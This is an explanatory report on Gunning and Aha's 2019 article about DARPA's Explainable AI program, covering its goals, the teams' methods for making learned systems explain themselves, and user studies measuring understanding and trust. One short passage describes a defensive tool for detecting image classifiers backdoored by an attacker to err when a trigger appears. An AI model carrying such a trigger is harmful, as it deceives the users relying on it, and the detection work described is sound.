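# Gunning and Aha's 2019 Article on DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program

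## The article and the goals it set out

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research on systems that give people understandable reasons for their outputs. Gunning and Aha's 2019 article, *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*, describes a four-year program to build such systems. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense, launched the program in May 2017. The article appeared in the summer 2019 issue of *AI Magazine* (volume 40, issue 2, pages 44–58), in a special section on deep learning and security.

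David Gunning managed the program for DARPA, and David Aha of the Naval Research Laboratory led the team that evaluated its systems. Gunning held master's degrees in computer science and cognitive psychology. DARPA's *The AI Intermediary* (2018) describes the job as his third tour as a program manager at the agency. A project from his second tour led to Siri. Gunning and Aha thank the heads of the funded research teams for contributing to the article. It is best read as the program's own account, since its descriptions of what each system can do come from people with a stake in the systems' success.

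Gunning and Aha's account stops short of the results of the first formal evaluations, held in fall 2018. They mention a program meeting in the winter of 2019 at which the results came out, but they report none of them. In an interview for TechTalks' *Inside DARPA's effort to create explainable artificial intelligence* (2019), published that January, Gunning said that the teams were still processing their tests and would present them in February, so results existed by the time the magazine appeared. The article's verdict that the program's technical strategies "merit further investigation" is based on demonstrations and early findings from the first year.

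The program's goals predate the article. In their retrospective, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) date the program's formulation to 2015. Gunning and Aha take their statement of its goal almost word for word from DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, published on August 10, 2016.

### Why learned systems are hard to explain

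Early AI programs reasoned with rules that people had written. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, had a rule that an infected patient who lived in California's San Joaquin Valley might have a fungal infection. Such programs could record the rules they had applied and print them in rough English. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review by the XAI program's psychology team, gives an example from XPLAIN, which advised doctors on the heart drug digitalis. When XPLAIN prompted a doctor for a patient's blood calcium level, the doctor could type "Why?" XPLAIN then displayed its goal (to begin therapy), the step it had reached (checking for sensitivities) and the check it was making (sensitivity due to calcium).

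Users wanted more than a recap of the program's steps. MYCIN's rule contains no reason why living in the valley should matter, because its designers had left the causes of disease out of the program. Doctors tended to ignore advice that came without a rationale. In one ranking of fifteen abilities that a diagnostic program should have, explaining its decisions to physicians came first, and never making a wrong diagnosis came fourteenth. By 1988 the researchers Johanna Moore and William Swartout were calling it a myth that a recap could serve as an explanation. Gunning and Aha accept the point and add that the early systems were too brittle for the real world. People "could never quite specify knowledge in the right way," Gunning said in AFCEA's *AI, Please Explain Yourself*.

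Machine learning removed the need to write the rules by hand. *Deep Models, Machine Learning, and Artificial Intelligence Applications in National and International Security* (Zhao and Flenner, 2019), the editorial to the magazine's special section, defines it as the part of AI in which a program works out the parameters of a function (its adjustable numbers) from data. In deep learning, the function has many layers, as in a deep neural network.

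Two forms of machine learning matter for the DARPA program. In supervised learning, people supply examples labeled with the right answers, and the system adjusts its parameters until its answers match. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and adjusts its parameters to collect more reward. *Ten AI Stepping Stones for Cybersecurity* (2019) illustrates supervised learning with labeled pictures of cats and dogs, and reinforcement learning with winning or losing a game.

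A learned model is a large set of numbers. An engineer can print all of them, along with every step of the arithmetic that led to an output, but the printout will contain nothing a person would recognize as a reason. MYCIN's record was at least made of phrases about patients and infections, whereas a learned model builds its own internal representations, which nobody has put into words. Gunning and Aha also see a tension between accuracy and explainability, which they illustrate with a chart that has since drawn criticism.

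### What DARPA meant by "explainable"

DARPA defines an explainable AI system as one that can explain its rationale to a human user, characterize its own strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in the future. The last two abilities go well beyond giving a reason for each output, so a program that justified every answer but left its user with no idea of where it tends to go wrong would not qualify. On the program's web page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, DARPA writes that new systems "will have" these three abilities, so the definition was also a target.

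*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) traces the abbreviation XAI to a 2004 paper by van Lent and colleagues, which the 2016 call cites. Gunning and Aha give two reasons why DARPA chose "explainable" over "interpretable", "comprehensible" and "transparent". DARPA wanted people to understand AI systems through effective explanations, and the program's researchers wanted to draw on what psychologists know about how people explain things to each other. The choice of word matters because the printout of a network's numbers makes the network entirely transparent without explaining anything.

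The overall goal was that users should "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Appropriate trust means relying on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong, which is different from trusting it more. Gunning gave AFCEA the example of a network that seemed to tell wolves from huskies. Researchers examined which parts of the pictures it was using and found that it was responding to snow, which appeared in the wolf photographs but not the husky ones. A user who knows this will rightly trust the network less on a snowy day. DARPA told bidders in its *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) that an explanation had to provide an understandable rationale but did not have to persuade the user of anything.

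### The concept figure

Gunning and Aha sum up the program's idea in a diagram with two halves, "Today" and "Tomorrow". In the "Today" half, a learning process turns training data into a learned function. The function receives a picture and returns "This is a cat", with a probability of 0.93. A user with a task looks at this output and has six questions for the machine.

In the second half, a new learning process produces an explainable model, from which reasons can be drawn, and an explanation interface presents those reasons to the user. The output is still "This is a cat", but it now comes with a list (fur, whiskers, claws) and a picture of a telling feature, and six statements replace the six questions.

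| Today | Tomorrow |
|---|---|
| Why did you do that? | I understand why |
| Why not something else? | I understand why not |
| When do you succeed? | I know when you'll succeed |
| When do you fail? | I know when you'll fail |
| When can I trust you? | I know when to trust you |
| How do I correct an error? | I know why you erred |

The six questions date from the start of the program. Gunning showed them to prospective bidders the day after the call came out, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016). By November 2017 he had added the cat, which appears in a progress briefing also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017).

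Gunning and Aha give only a tentative answer to the question about correcting errors, writing that explanations will "perhaps" let users correct mistakes. A user who knows why a system erred may still not know how to fix it, and DARPA had conceded in its 2016 call that such correction was beyond most machine learning techniques of the time.

The cat example also leaves most of the table unaddressed. Fur, whiskers and claws explain why the system called this picture a cat, but the user cannot tell from them when it will fail on other pictures. Gunning responded to this problem in the interview with TechTalks by distinguishing local explanations, which concern one decision, from global ones, which concern the system's general logic. Some teams would provide a global explanation. Others would provide only local ones and rely on the user to build a mental model from them, that is, a personal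 understanding of how the system works and what it will do next. Only experiments can settle whether people do build such a model from a series of single cases.

### The analyst and the flagged item

Gunning and Aha's first example of a user is an intelligence analyst who receives recommendations from software that searches huge collections of video, images and other data. The software might flag a clip as "two trucks performing a loading activity", the sample output in the article's illustration of the problem. The analyst must then decide whether to report the clip as evidence, investigate further or drop it.

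The flag may be a false alarm, or conditions may have changed since the software was trained, so that the patterns it learned no longer hold (Gunning and Aha call this concept drift). Even if the label is correct, the analyst still has to decide whether the clip supports or contradicts her hypothesis. A label with a probability is little help with any of this. If the system also marked the part of the image it based the label on, she could check whether it contained trucks or just shadows. If she knew that the system did badly on night footage, she could discount what it flagged at night. If the explanation mentioned crates and a forklift, she could consider whether that sort of cargo fitted her hypothesis.

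Gunning told TechTalks about an analyst he met early in the program who had to put her own name on every recommendation she sent forward. If one was wrong, she would be blamed, not the algorithm. Scientific American's *Demystifying the Black Box That Is AI* has a similar story from Jason Matheny of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. He asked analysts whether they would use an AI model that forecast world events, and their answer depended on whether they could explain the model to a decision maker such as the secretary of defense. These analysts needed explanations they could pass on to a third person, but the concept figure shows only a user and a machine, and none of the six questions covers that need.

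### The intended user

Gunning and Aha define the user as someone who depends on a system's decisions, recommendations or actions and therefore needs to understand its rationale. In the question-and-answer sheet, DARPA had been more specific, describing the user as an expert in the task but not in machine learning or AI. For the second phase of the program, DARPA planned to pick test subjects with average expertise in the problem at hand and did not intend to compare users at different skill levels. Teams did not have to tailor explanations to what a particular person knew. DARPA expected that users would need to interact with an explanation and explore it in more detail, but a team that could provide the perfect explanation in one turn was free to do so.

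This leaves out engineers who want to debug a network. Gunning told TechTalks he was glad of that because developers were already getting plenty of new tools. In the same interview he called the program's user a "lay user", which is looser than the 2016 wording because a user such as an intelligence analyst is an expert in intelligence, though not in neural networks.

The decision against tailoring fits poorly with research that the program funded. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* lists projects, from the 1980s on, that fitted explanations to the user's knowledge or goals, and it quotes Moore and Swartout's call for explanations "tailored to the needs of individual users". DARPA's only stated reason was that variation in expertise was not critical to the program. Assuming a single standard user does make many different systems easier to compare.

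### Who was to do what

Three research challenges followed from the concept figure: to make models more explainable, to design interfaces that explain them, and to find out what an explanation needs psychologically to work. DARPA gave the first two to eleven developer teams and required each to deliver both a model and an interface. It had argued in the 2016 call that breakthroughs were more likely if specialists in machine learning and in human-computer interaction worked together. A twelfth team, under the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, took on the psychology. It had to review what researchers know about explanation, develop a model of how explanation works and advise the other teams.

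DARPA had expected to pay each developer team between $800,000 and $2 million a year. For eleven teams, that would come to roughly $9 million to $22 million a year. Gunning and Aha do not give the actual cost.

The government took no bids for the role of evaluator and gave it to one of its own laboratories, the Naval Research Laboratory. The laboratory, which Gunning and Aha call independent, was separate from the developer teams but part of the program, and the head of its evaluation team co-wrote the article.

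The developer teams worked in two problem areas, each joining a major branch of machine learning to a military need. In data analytics, the system learned, mainly by supervised learning, to classify events of interest to an analyst in a mixture of media. In autonomy, the system used reinforcement learning to acquire a decision policy, a way of choosing what to do next, for a simulated vehicle or other autonomous agent. The military need for autonomy was still mostly in the future. The Defense Department wanted semiautonomous systems to assist its forces, but Gunning acknowledged to TechTalks that systems trained by deep learning were "not quite out on the field yet".

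In the 2016 call, the typical user in the autonomy area was a test operator who would have to judge whether a new system suited missions its designers had not planned for. In the article, the typical user is an operator who sends a vehicle along a route. This operator gets an explanation in a debriefing after the mission and uses it to decide which tasks to delegate next time, whereas the analyst needs one while deciding about the flagged item.

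Three of the eleven teams worked on both autonomy and data analytics, three on autonomy alone, and five on data analytics alone. The program was unclassified, and DARPA did not require the teams' first test problems to relate to defense. Many of the systems Gunning and Aha describe play video games or answer questions about photographs.

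## How the eleven teams tried to make systems explain themselves

DARPA expected explainable models to come from three strategies: deep explanation, interpretable models and model induction. The strategies differ in what a team starts with and what it produces.

In deep explanation, a team alters a deep neural network or its training so that it learns features people can recognize, or trains a second network to put the first one's decisions into words. Gunning and Aha suggest that image-captioning software could be extended to produce these explanations. The second network would not have to identify the features the first one used, so its explanations could be convincing and still give the wrong reasons.

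Teams that build interpretable models use structures people can read, such as a list of if-then rules or a diagram of causes. One of Gunning and Aha's examples is a method that learned lists of rules for predicting strokes. A doctor can follow such a list from the patient's record to the prediction without a separate explanation.

In model induction, a team treats a finished model as a black box. The team feeds it inputs, records the outputs and fits a simpler model to the results. This works even if the model's owner keeps its internals secret, but the simpler model is only an approximation. If it agrees with the original on 95 percent of cases, its explanations are wrong for the other 5 percent. They may also be wrong for some of the 95 percent, since two models can reach the same answer in different ways.

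### Rutgers: choosing examples

The Rutgers University team treated explanation as a kind of teaching. Its method, Bayesian teaching, searches the training data for a small set of examples that would lead a learner to the same conclusion, or inference, as the model. The rule is:

P(examples | inference) ∝ P(inference | examples) × P(examples)

The left side is the probability of choosing a particular set of examples to teach the inference. On the right, P(inference | examples) is the probability that a learner who sees the set will make the inference, and P(examples) is any preference the teacher had beforehand, for instance for smaller sets. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results must be scaled to add up to one.

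In an invented case, three candidate teaching sets are equally likely beforehand and lead a learner to the inference with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The method divides each of these by their sum, 1.8, so it chooses the sets with probabilities 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. If the weakest set is much shorter, and the teacher therefore gives it four times the prior weight of each of the others, its probability rises to 0.44 and that of the best set falls to 0.33.

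In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021), a user guesses whether a classifier labeled a picture "barn" or "flagpole". The team's method picks two pictures of barns and two of flagpoles that lead a second model, which stands in for the user, to the classifier's answer. The team uses a stand-in because nobody knows the exact probability that a person will draw a given conclusion from four pictures. The user also sees saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected the classifier's output.

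The examples will help people only as far as people learn like the stand-in learner. Members of the same team later conceded that this was a weak point. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) reported that the stand-in's predictions had correlated only weakly with what people inferred.

### Charles River: removing concepts to see what changes

Charles River Analytics, a research company in Massachusetts, wanted explanations in terms of cause and effect. *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations* (Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg, 2018) describes how this works for a network that detects pedestrians.

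The researchers first insert small networks called autoencoders at several depths in the network. Each autoencoder compresses the activity at its depth into a limited number of features and rebuilds the activity from them. Training favors features that are few, smooth and independent, and it penalizes any rebuilding that changes the network's answer. The researchers then switch off each feature with a probability of 0.1 and record the effects deeper in the network. They switch off features because switching off single neurons, though simpler, could produce patterns of activity that no real picture would cause.

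From these records they fit a causal model, in which the features at each depth depend on those at the depth before. The effect of a feature on the output is

P(output | do(feature = value)) − P(output)

where "do" means that the experimenter sets the feature instead of merely observing it. The distinction matters because heads and feet usually appear together, so observation alone cannot separate their effects. One feature, which seemed to capture a person's outline, had an average effect of 0.097 on the pedestrian detector's output. Another, which seemed to capture feet, had an effect of 0.0007, so the detector probably makes little use of feet.

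Gunning and Aha write that the system identifies how a network represents concepts that users have defined. In Harradon and colleagues' experiments, however, autoencoders found the features, and people then interpreted them by looking at similar pictures. The researchers left linking parts of the network to labeled concepts such as "head" for future work. They also did not test whether the explanations helped anyone.

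### Raytheon BBN: putting neurons into words

Raytheon BBN Technologies built a system for visual question answering, in which a user asks a question about a picture in ordinary language. The team matched individual neurons in the network to concepts such as "wheel" and "handlebars". When those neurons are active during a decision, the system can use them to explain in a sentence, for example, that the object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars.

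The user can also see the part of the picture that most influenced the relevant neurons, along with similar cases from the training data. The system also explains why it rejected other answers, such as "motorcycle", which addresses one of the six questions in DARPA's concept figure.

The method depends on each neuron having a meaning that fits into a word or two. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), Oregon State's account of its image research, warns that one neuron can respond to several unrelated features. If the "wheel" neuron also responds to dinner plates, the sentence about the bicycle may be false. *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues, 2018) adds that matching neurons to concepts requires a large collection of labeled pictures and can find only the concepts in that collection.

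### Oregon State: compressing a decision

Oregon State University's agents for strategy games were ordinary programs with some choices left open. The team used reinforcement learning to train a "decision network" to make each choice. It then trained an explanation network to compress the decision network's logic into a few "x-features", which experts could label.

The explanation network is trained to make its x-features reproduce the original network's output, retain enough information to rebuild part of that network's internal activity, and overlap as little as possible. If it did not have to rebuild that activity, the explanation network could learn a single feature that copied the output without explaining it.

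Hamidi-Haines and colleagues tested the labeling on photographs of birds. For each of 12 species, the explanation network reduced 4,096 features to five "x-features" with almost no change in accuracy. Five people looked at heat maps of the important x-features and sorted the maps into groups with names such as "eye" and "wing". For most species they left roughly 20 to 40 percent of the maps unnamed, often because the highlighted area looked like noise. A single x-feature could also cover several concepts.

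The 2021 account gives an example of such mixing. One x-feature marked the red patch on the head in pictures of male downy woodpeckers, but a different area in pictures of females, which have no red patch. The compression was mathematically sound, since either cue was enough to identify the species, but no single label would fit both.

In a user study, the visualizations raised people's accuracy from 56 to 72 percent when telling apart five similar kinds of seagull. A study with breast cancer cells found no gain, because people soon learned to classify the cells almost as well as the network. Both studies measured how well people did the network's job rather than how well they understood the network.

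### The other seven teams

The remaining teams' plans for the program's first phase varied widely:

| Team | Model | Interface | Test problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Networks with explicit modules, plus extra networks that justify decisions | Explanations chosen with the user's beliefs in mind | Driving, StarCraft II, questions about pictures |
| UCLA | Graphs that break scenes and tasks into parts, causes and plans | Dialogue about parts, causes and the value of an action | Camera networks, virtual robots, simulated driving |
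| PARC | Deep networks linked to a model of human thinking | Map of a flight, divided into explainable segments | Simulated drone |
| Carnegie Mellon | Explainable reinforcement learning, plus tools for existing agents | Interactive explanations, including descriptions of an agent's behavior | Atari games, service robots, educational software |
| SRI | Networks that weight the relevant parts of an input or generate visual evidence | Written justification with the evidence highlighted | Questions about pictures and movies |
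| UT Dallas | Probabilistic logic designed for fast calculation | Display in which users can correct the model and add knowledge | Activities in cooking and biology-lab videos |
| Texas A&M | Simple model trained to mimic a deep network | Heat maps and clusters of topics | Social media, news sites, pictures |

Gunning and Aha provide little evidence that any of this helped users. For most teams, they report only that a system had run on a test problem. They write that users performed substantially better in SRI's initial studies, but they give no figures or number of participants. They also report, without numbers, that explanations in Rutgers's studies made people reason more accurately about a model and helped them judge when to trust it. They write that Texas A&M's system kept a "competitive" detection performance, but they do not say which systems they compared it with.

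Matt Turek of DARPA reported firmer results later, in a 2021 briefing titled *Explainable AI (XAI)*. He described a Carnegie Mellon tool for finding "poisoned" image classifiers, which an attacker has trained to make mistakes whenever a certain trigger appears in the picture. The tool generates altered pictures that hint at the trigger, and the user then tests possible triggers on the classifier. As of September 2020, a person with the tool did better than automated detectors alone. Turek also reported that Berkeley's self-driving software became safer when people could give it advice as written rules, and that this raised users' trust more than explanations alone did.

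### Agents with nothing to explain

The Charles River team trained an agent to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player moves around a board and avoids enemies. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) recall in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* that the agent seemed clever because it would approach an enemy and turn away at the last moment. They wanted to explain such a move by showing what the agent would have done without the enemy. At first the explanations made no sense, for a reason that had little to do with the way they were produced.

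After much debugging, the team began to suspect that the agent itself was the problem. They removed enemies, moved the player and marked parts of the board as already visited. The agent's score fell sharply each time, even when the change made the game no harder. It had memorized good moves for familiar situations but learned no general rule about enemies. Druce and colleagues compare the agent to an actor who leaves the room because the script says so and would not know what to do in another scene.

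Other training methods and games had the same problem to varying degrees. The team trained agents on 10,000 variants of CoinRun, a game with many different levels. An agent trained with PPO, which adjusts the policy directly, then succeeded in 90 percent of new variants. The Amidar agent's method, DQN, estimates the value of each action, and an agent trained with it succeeded in 80 percent.

These results expose an assumption in DARPA's concept figure, which shows a better learning process and a good interface leading to "I understand why". For the Amidar agent, the accurate answer to "Why did you do that?" was that it had learned to make that move in that position. An operator would have learned nothing from that answer about the next mission, except that the agent might fail.

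Causal models also produced too many explanations. Many changes to a situation could have altered an agent's decision, and the system had to select a few to present. Druce and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a standard puzzle from philosophy, in which flowers die because nobody watered them. The flowers would have lived if the gardener or the Queen of England had watered them, but people regard only the gardener's failure as an explanation. The team did not find a general way to automate that judgment.

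### Users with firm beliefs of their own

Charles River used the strategy game StarCraft II for its final study. Participants defended a base and could hand some of their troops to an AI helper. The team deliberately gave the helper faults that made it fail in about a third of the rounds. One fault appeared whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines.

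Participants' understanding and scores improved after they received explanations, and the team found no evidence of significant improvement without them. Some players learned to lure enemies out of the bottom left. But the Amidar agent's failures, unlike a planted fault, did not follow a rule that could be stated in one sentence.

The participants had 50 to 100 hours of experience with StarCraft II, which gave them strong expectations. Some dismissed the helper as terrible after seeing it fail a few times. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail that way. Many thought the helper had feelings or tactics, such as a fear of large enemies, when it was only attacking whatever was nearest. To correct these beliefs, the team had participants read explanations aloud and showed them sharply contrasting examples of good and bad play.

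Druce and colleagues concluded that explanations must fit the particular user and situation, which conflicts with DARPA's decision not to require tailoring. Researchers from the Oregon State project have since run a study with 69 participants to find out which people explanations fail to help, and why (Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, 2025).

At Rutgers, Yang and colleagues asked people to predict which of two labels a classifier had chosen for a photograph. Without explanations, people were right 85 percent of the time when the classifier was correct but only 33 percent of the time when it was wrong, because they assumed it would choose the same label they would. With examples and saliency maps, their accuracy rose to 44 percent when the classifier was wrong but fell to 79 percent when it was correct. Overall accuracy rose from 49.8 to 55.0 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected from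 random guessing.

Rutgers also tested its method on radiology, in what Turek describes as a collaboration with GE Healthcare. For *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021) recruited seven radiology residents and a medical student. The AI looked for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. After seeing four examples and the saliency maps, participants correctly predicted the AI's diagnosis in six of eight cases on average.

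Participants then decided whether to certify the AI for similar images. They certified it in 46 of the 64 cases where it was right and 25 of the 64 where it was wrong. This is some evidence of appropriate trust, but the study had only eight participants and no comparison group without explanations. Adding examples to the saliency maps made no reliable difference to certification, although the method was designed mainly to choose examples. In 16 of the 25 mistaken certifications, participants said they agreed with the AI's diagnosis, and an explanation is a weak safeguard when the user makes the same mistake as the AI.

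The saliency maps may have been unusually good because radiologists had marked the affected areas in the training images, and the maps showed the AI's estimate for each pixel. Many medical classifiers learn only from a label for the whole image. *Clinical Domain Knowledge-Derived Template Improves Post Hoc AI Explanations in Pneumothorax Classification* (2024) cites a benchmark in which a highly accurate classifier's heat maps overlapped with only 7.0 percent of the lesion area.

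Oregon State's image researchers found in many of their studies that simple heat maps raised people's trust in a network without improving their predictions of its output, and sometimes made those predictions worse. One cause is that a network's answer may have several sufficient explanations, as it did for about 30 percent of the pictures the team examined, but a single heat map shows only one. When the team showed several explanations together, people's accuracy at predicting how the network would respond to partly hidden pictures rose from 57 to 86 percent, but they took 70 percent longer.

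### Reviewing an agent's decisions

*From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes Oregon State's whole series of studies on games, which began by comparing explanations and ended with a procedure for using them. In the first study, 124 people watched an agent decide which of four areas to attack. Some saw saliency maps, some saw bars showing the rewards the agent expected from each action, some saw both, and some saw neither.

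Only the group that saw both kinds of explanation described the agent's reasoning significantly better than the group that saw none. Predictions of the agent's next move varied greatly from one decision to another, and no group showed signs of improvement over the session. Predictions are also hard to score fairly when an agent has many options. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy*, later studied that problem with 86 participants and an agent that had 36 possible actions.

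The team suspected that people could not form a coherent picture of an agent that lacked a coherent model of its game. They therefore built an agent that predicts future states of the game and searches through them before it acts. In a study with 22 participants, those who could see these predictions made 48 comments about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanations, compared with 20 from those who saw explanations without the predictions. These counts measure how often participants used the explanations, but not whether their comments were correct.

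The most helpful method was adapted from the US Army's after-action review, a structured debriefing from the 1970s. Before watching part of a game, the user writes down what should happen. Afterward, the user describes what happened, studies the explanation, and writes down why the agent acted as it did and what to change. The team then asked people who knew strategy games, but not AI, to find ten flaws in an agent's reasoning.

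Everyone had the same explanations, but only some followed the procedure. Those who followed it filed an average of 13.2 problem reports, compared with 6.3 for the others. They found more of the ten flaws, and a larger share of their reports was correct, so the extra reports were not just guesses. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) suggests that labeling the problems may also have helped people see general flaws beyond individual errors. DARPA had asked its teams for a model and an interface, but this improvement came from telling people how to use them.

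## The model of how explanations affect people, and the plan to test it

The psychology team at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition had to work out how an explanation affects the person who receives it. Its literature review covered 591 works at first and 152 more later, according to *Conceptual Model and Measurement Issues for Explainable AI* (2019), a set of slides by the team's head, Robert Hoffman. The team summarized its ideas in a diagram of the explanation process, which Gunning and Aha print as an "initial model". They write that the evaluator was using it to test the developer teams' systems.

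In the diagram, the system gives the user an explanation, which revises the user's mental model. A better mental model improves how well the user and the system do their task together. At first, the user may trust or mistrust the system without good reason, but appropriate trust later replaces that attitude and enables appropriate use.

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, present this chain as a hypothesis, and any step in it could fail. A user might like an explanation but learn nothing from it, or learn something true but irrelevant to the task. The labels on the diagram's arrows mostly describe success, but Gunning and Aha write in the text that the user's mental model may "enable, or decrease" performance and that the resulting trust may be inappropriate.

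The diagram attaches tests to the explanation, the mental model and the task performance, but none to trust. Gunning and Aha fill that gap in a table of measures, which also covers the accuracy of the learned model:

| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Model performance | Accuracy of the learned model, compared with the best nonexplainable systems |
| Explanation goodness | Whether the explanation meets set criteria |
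| Explanation satisfaction | The user's rating of the explanation's completeness, usefulness and accuracy |
| Mental model | The user's understanding of the system and ability to predict it in new situations |
| Task performance | The user's success at the task the system supports |
| Appropriate trust and reliance | Whether the user knows when to trust the system and when not to |

### Rating the explanation

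Goodness and satisfaction differ mainly in who judges them. Researchers who did not build the system assess goodness using a checklist, with questions such as whether an explanation is detailed enough. Users rate their own satisfaction after working with the system. The two lists of questions are nearly the same, but an explanation that passes the researchers' checklist may still be of no use to a user with a particular job to do.

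Neither rating can establish that an explanation is true. Hoffman's slides list fidelity first among the criteria in the literature for a good explanation. But in the checklist in *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), the journal version of the team's work on measurement, none of the seven questions is about whether the explanation matches what the system did. Users rate an explanation's accuracy, but they cannot look inside a neural network to check it. A system that gives fluent, convincing but wrong reasons could score well on both lists.

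The early evidence for the satisfaction scale was thin. Thirty-five people at a DARPA-sponsored meeting of XAI researchers vetted the questions for Hoffman and colleagues, and only three of them identified as psychologists. Eight volunteers then used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference that was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The bad explanations were also easy to pick out, because the researchers had made them sparse and added irrelevant details and false statements.

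### Finding out what the user understands

A mental model is harder to measure because it is in the user's head. Hoffman and colleagues list eleven ways to find out what it contains. Researchers can ask users to predict what the system will do, to think aloud while they work, to draw a diagram of the system or to find mistakes in an explanation of it. They can also break a user's account into separate statements and compare these with an expert's. The team's sample explanation of cruise control contains six such statements, including that a magnet is mounted on the drive shaft. By this measure, a user who gave three of the six would have a mental model that was 50 percent complete.

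The team recommends using more than one method because the results can disagree. In one study it cites, people who drew better diagrams of a system were no better at predicting its behavior. In another, people ran a simulated industrial process well even though their understanding of it was limited or wrong. This doesn't fit easily with the model's diagram, in which better understanding leads to better performance. In 2018 the team proposed that researchers could use performance as a stand-in for understanding once a small study had shown that the two agreed. In the 2023 version, the team still allows this but warns that some XAI work had simply assumed the agreement.

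Measuring a mental model can also change it. People learn by explaining things to themselves, and asking them to predict a system's next move and give reasons makes them do this. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, the team's literature review, warns that experiments implicitly require such self-explanation of participants. People in a group that receives no explanations may therefore work some out for themselves, which would make the system's explanations look less useful than they are.

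Explanations can also do harm. Hoffman and colleagues point out that when an explanation gives too much detail, or users can't ask questions, it can stifle their curiosity and leave a flawed mental model in place. They suggest asking users why they wanted an explanation and offering a list of reasons, such as being surprised by what the AI did. Gunning and Aha's table has no measure of curiosity.

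*Measures for explainable AI* mentions findings from outside the program that people may need fewer than ten cases to form a reasonable mental model. Hoffman was less hopeful in 2019, complaining that explanations of single decisions did not address the core problem, which he took to be reasoning that draws on knowledge of the world and adapts to context.

### Why less trust can be better

In *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021), the same team writes that an explanation should raise trust only where trust is justified. The team's 2023 trust scale cannot show whether that has happened. One of its eight statements is that the user can count on the tool "to be correct all the time". Anyone who strongly agrees with that about a fallible system trusts it too much, so a high score can reflect unjustified trust.

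Trust also changes with experience. Hoffman and colleagues describe a skeptical user who comes to trust a system after a good explanation, then sees it make a mistake no person would make and stops believing any of its output. Further explanations may restore a reasonable level of trust. A questionnaire given only at the end of the experiment would not record these changes, so the team recommends repeating some of the questions during the experiment.

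What users accept and reject is better evidence of appropriate trust. In an invented case, a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Users see each answer and either accept it or choose the opposite:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 76 | 74 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 14 | 6 |
| Right answers rejected | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 6 | 14 |
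| User's score | 82 | 88 |

The score is the number of right answers users accept plus the number of wrong answers they reject. With explanations, users catch eight more of the system's mistakes but also reject two more of its right answers. They have become better at telling when the system is wrong, but a researcher who counted only acceptances would see a drop from 90 to 80 and conclude that the explanations had damaged trust.

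More persuasive explanations could have the opposite effect. If users accepted 78 right answers and 17 wrong ones, acceptance would rise to 95 but the score would fall to 81.

Hoffman and colleagues also think users must explore the limits of a system's competence before they can rely on it appropriately. Gunning and Aha agree that users need to examine borderline cases, including ways to fool a neural network. A user who only receives explanations, as in the diagram, may never come across those cases.

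### The four test conditions

In Gunning and Aha's plan, people do a task under four conditions. In three of them, people use the explainable system, which gives its answers without explanations, with full explanations, or with partial explanations from which the researchers have removed some features. In the fourth, the control, they use a conventional state-of-the-art system that cannot produce explanations.

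Comparing full explanations with none isolates the effect of the explanations, because the underlying model is the same. Comparing full with partial explanations shows what a particular feature contributes, such as whether a heat map adds anything to a written sentence. Comparing the conventional system with the explainable one when its explanations are turned off shows what users gain or lose from the change of model alone.

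Suppose that users in the invented case would score 86 with a conventional system. Switching to the explainable model without explanations lowers their score by four points, to 82. Adding the explanations raises it by six, to 88, for a net gain of two. A team that tested only the finished product against the conventional system would see the two-point gain but not know that the explanations had added six.

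The plan has no condition in which people work without any AI. If the same users would score 90 on their own, even the system with explanations would be lowering their performance, and none of the four conditions would show it.

The table also doesn't specify how high a score has to be. Hoffman and colleagues distinguish a measure from a metric, by which they mean a threshold for calling a result good or bad. A success rate of about 90 percent might mean trouble for a surgeon who specializes in carpal tunnel operations but would be remarkable for a spinal surgeon. They write that such thresholds come from policy. Without them, a team could report an improvement, but nobody could tell whether its system had passed.

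### What became of the 2016 plan

In its 2016 call, DARPA asked the psychology team for a computational model of explanation, due after 24 months. In each year of the second phase, the team was to show that the model could predict how well the developer teams' explanations would work. Gunning and Aha's schedule mentions only a "theoretical model". Gunning, Vorm and colleagues admit in their 2021 retrospective that a computational model proved "a bridge too far" and that the team produced descriptive models instead.

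A descriptive model is much harder to prove wrong than a computational one. A computational model might have predicted that a certain explanation would raise users' scores by five points, and a gain of one point would have counted against it. The diagram gives no sizes for its effects, so it is compatible with either result. *Measures for explainable AI* calls the diagram "deficient" as a psychological model, though useful for showing what to measure. It also includes a second diagram without fixed stages, since people rarely make sense of a complex system in one go.

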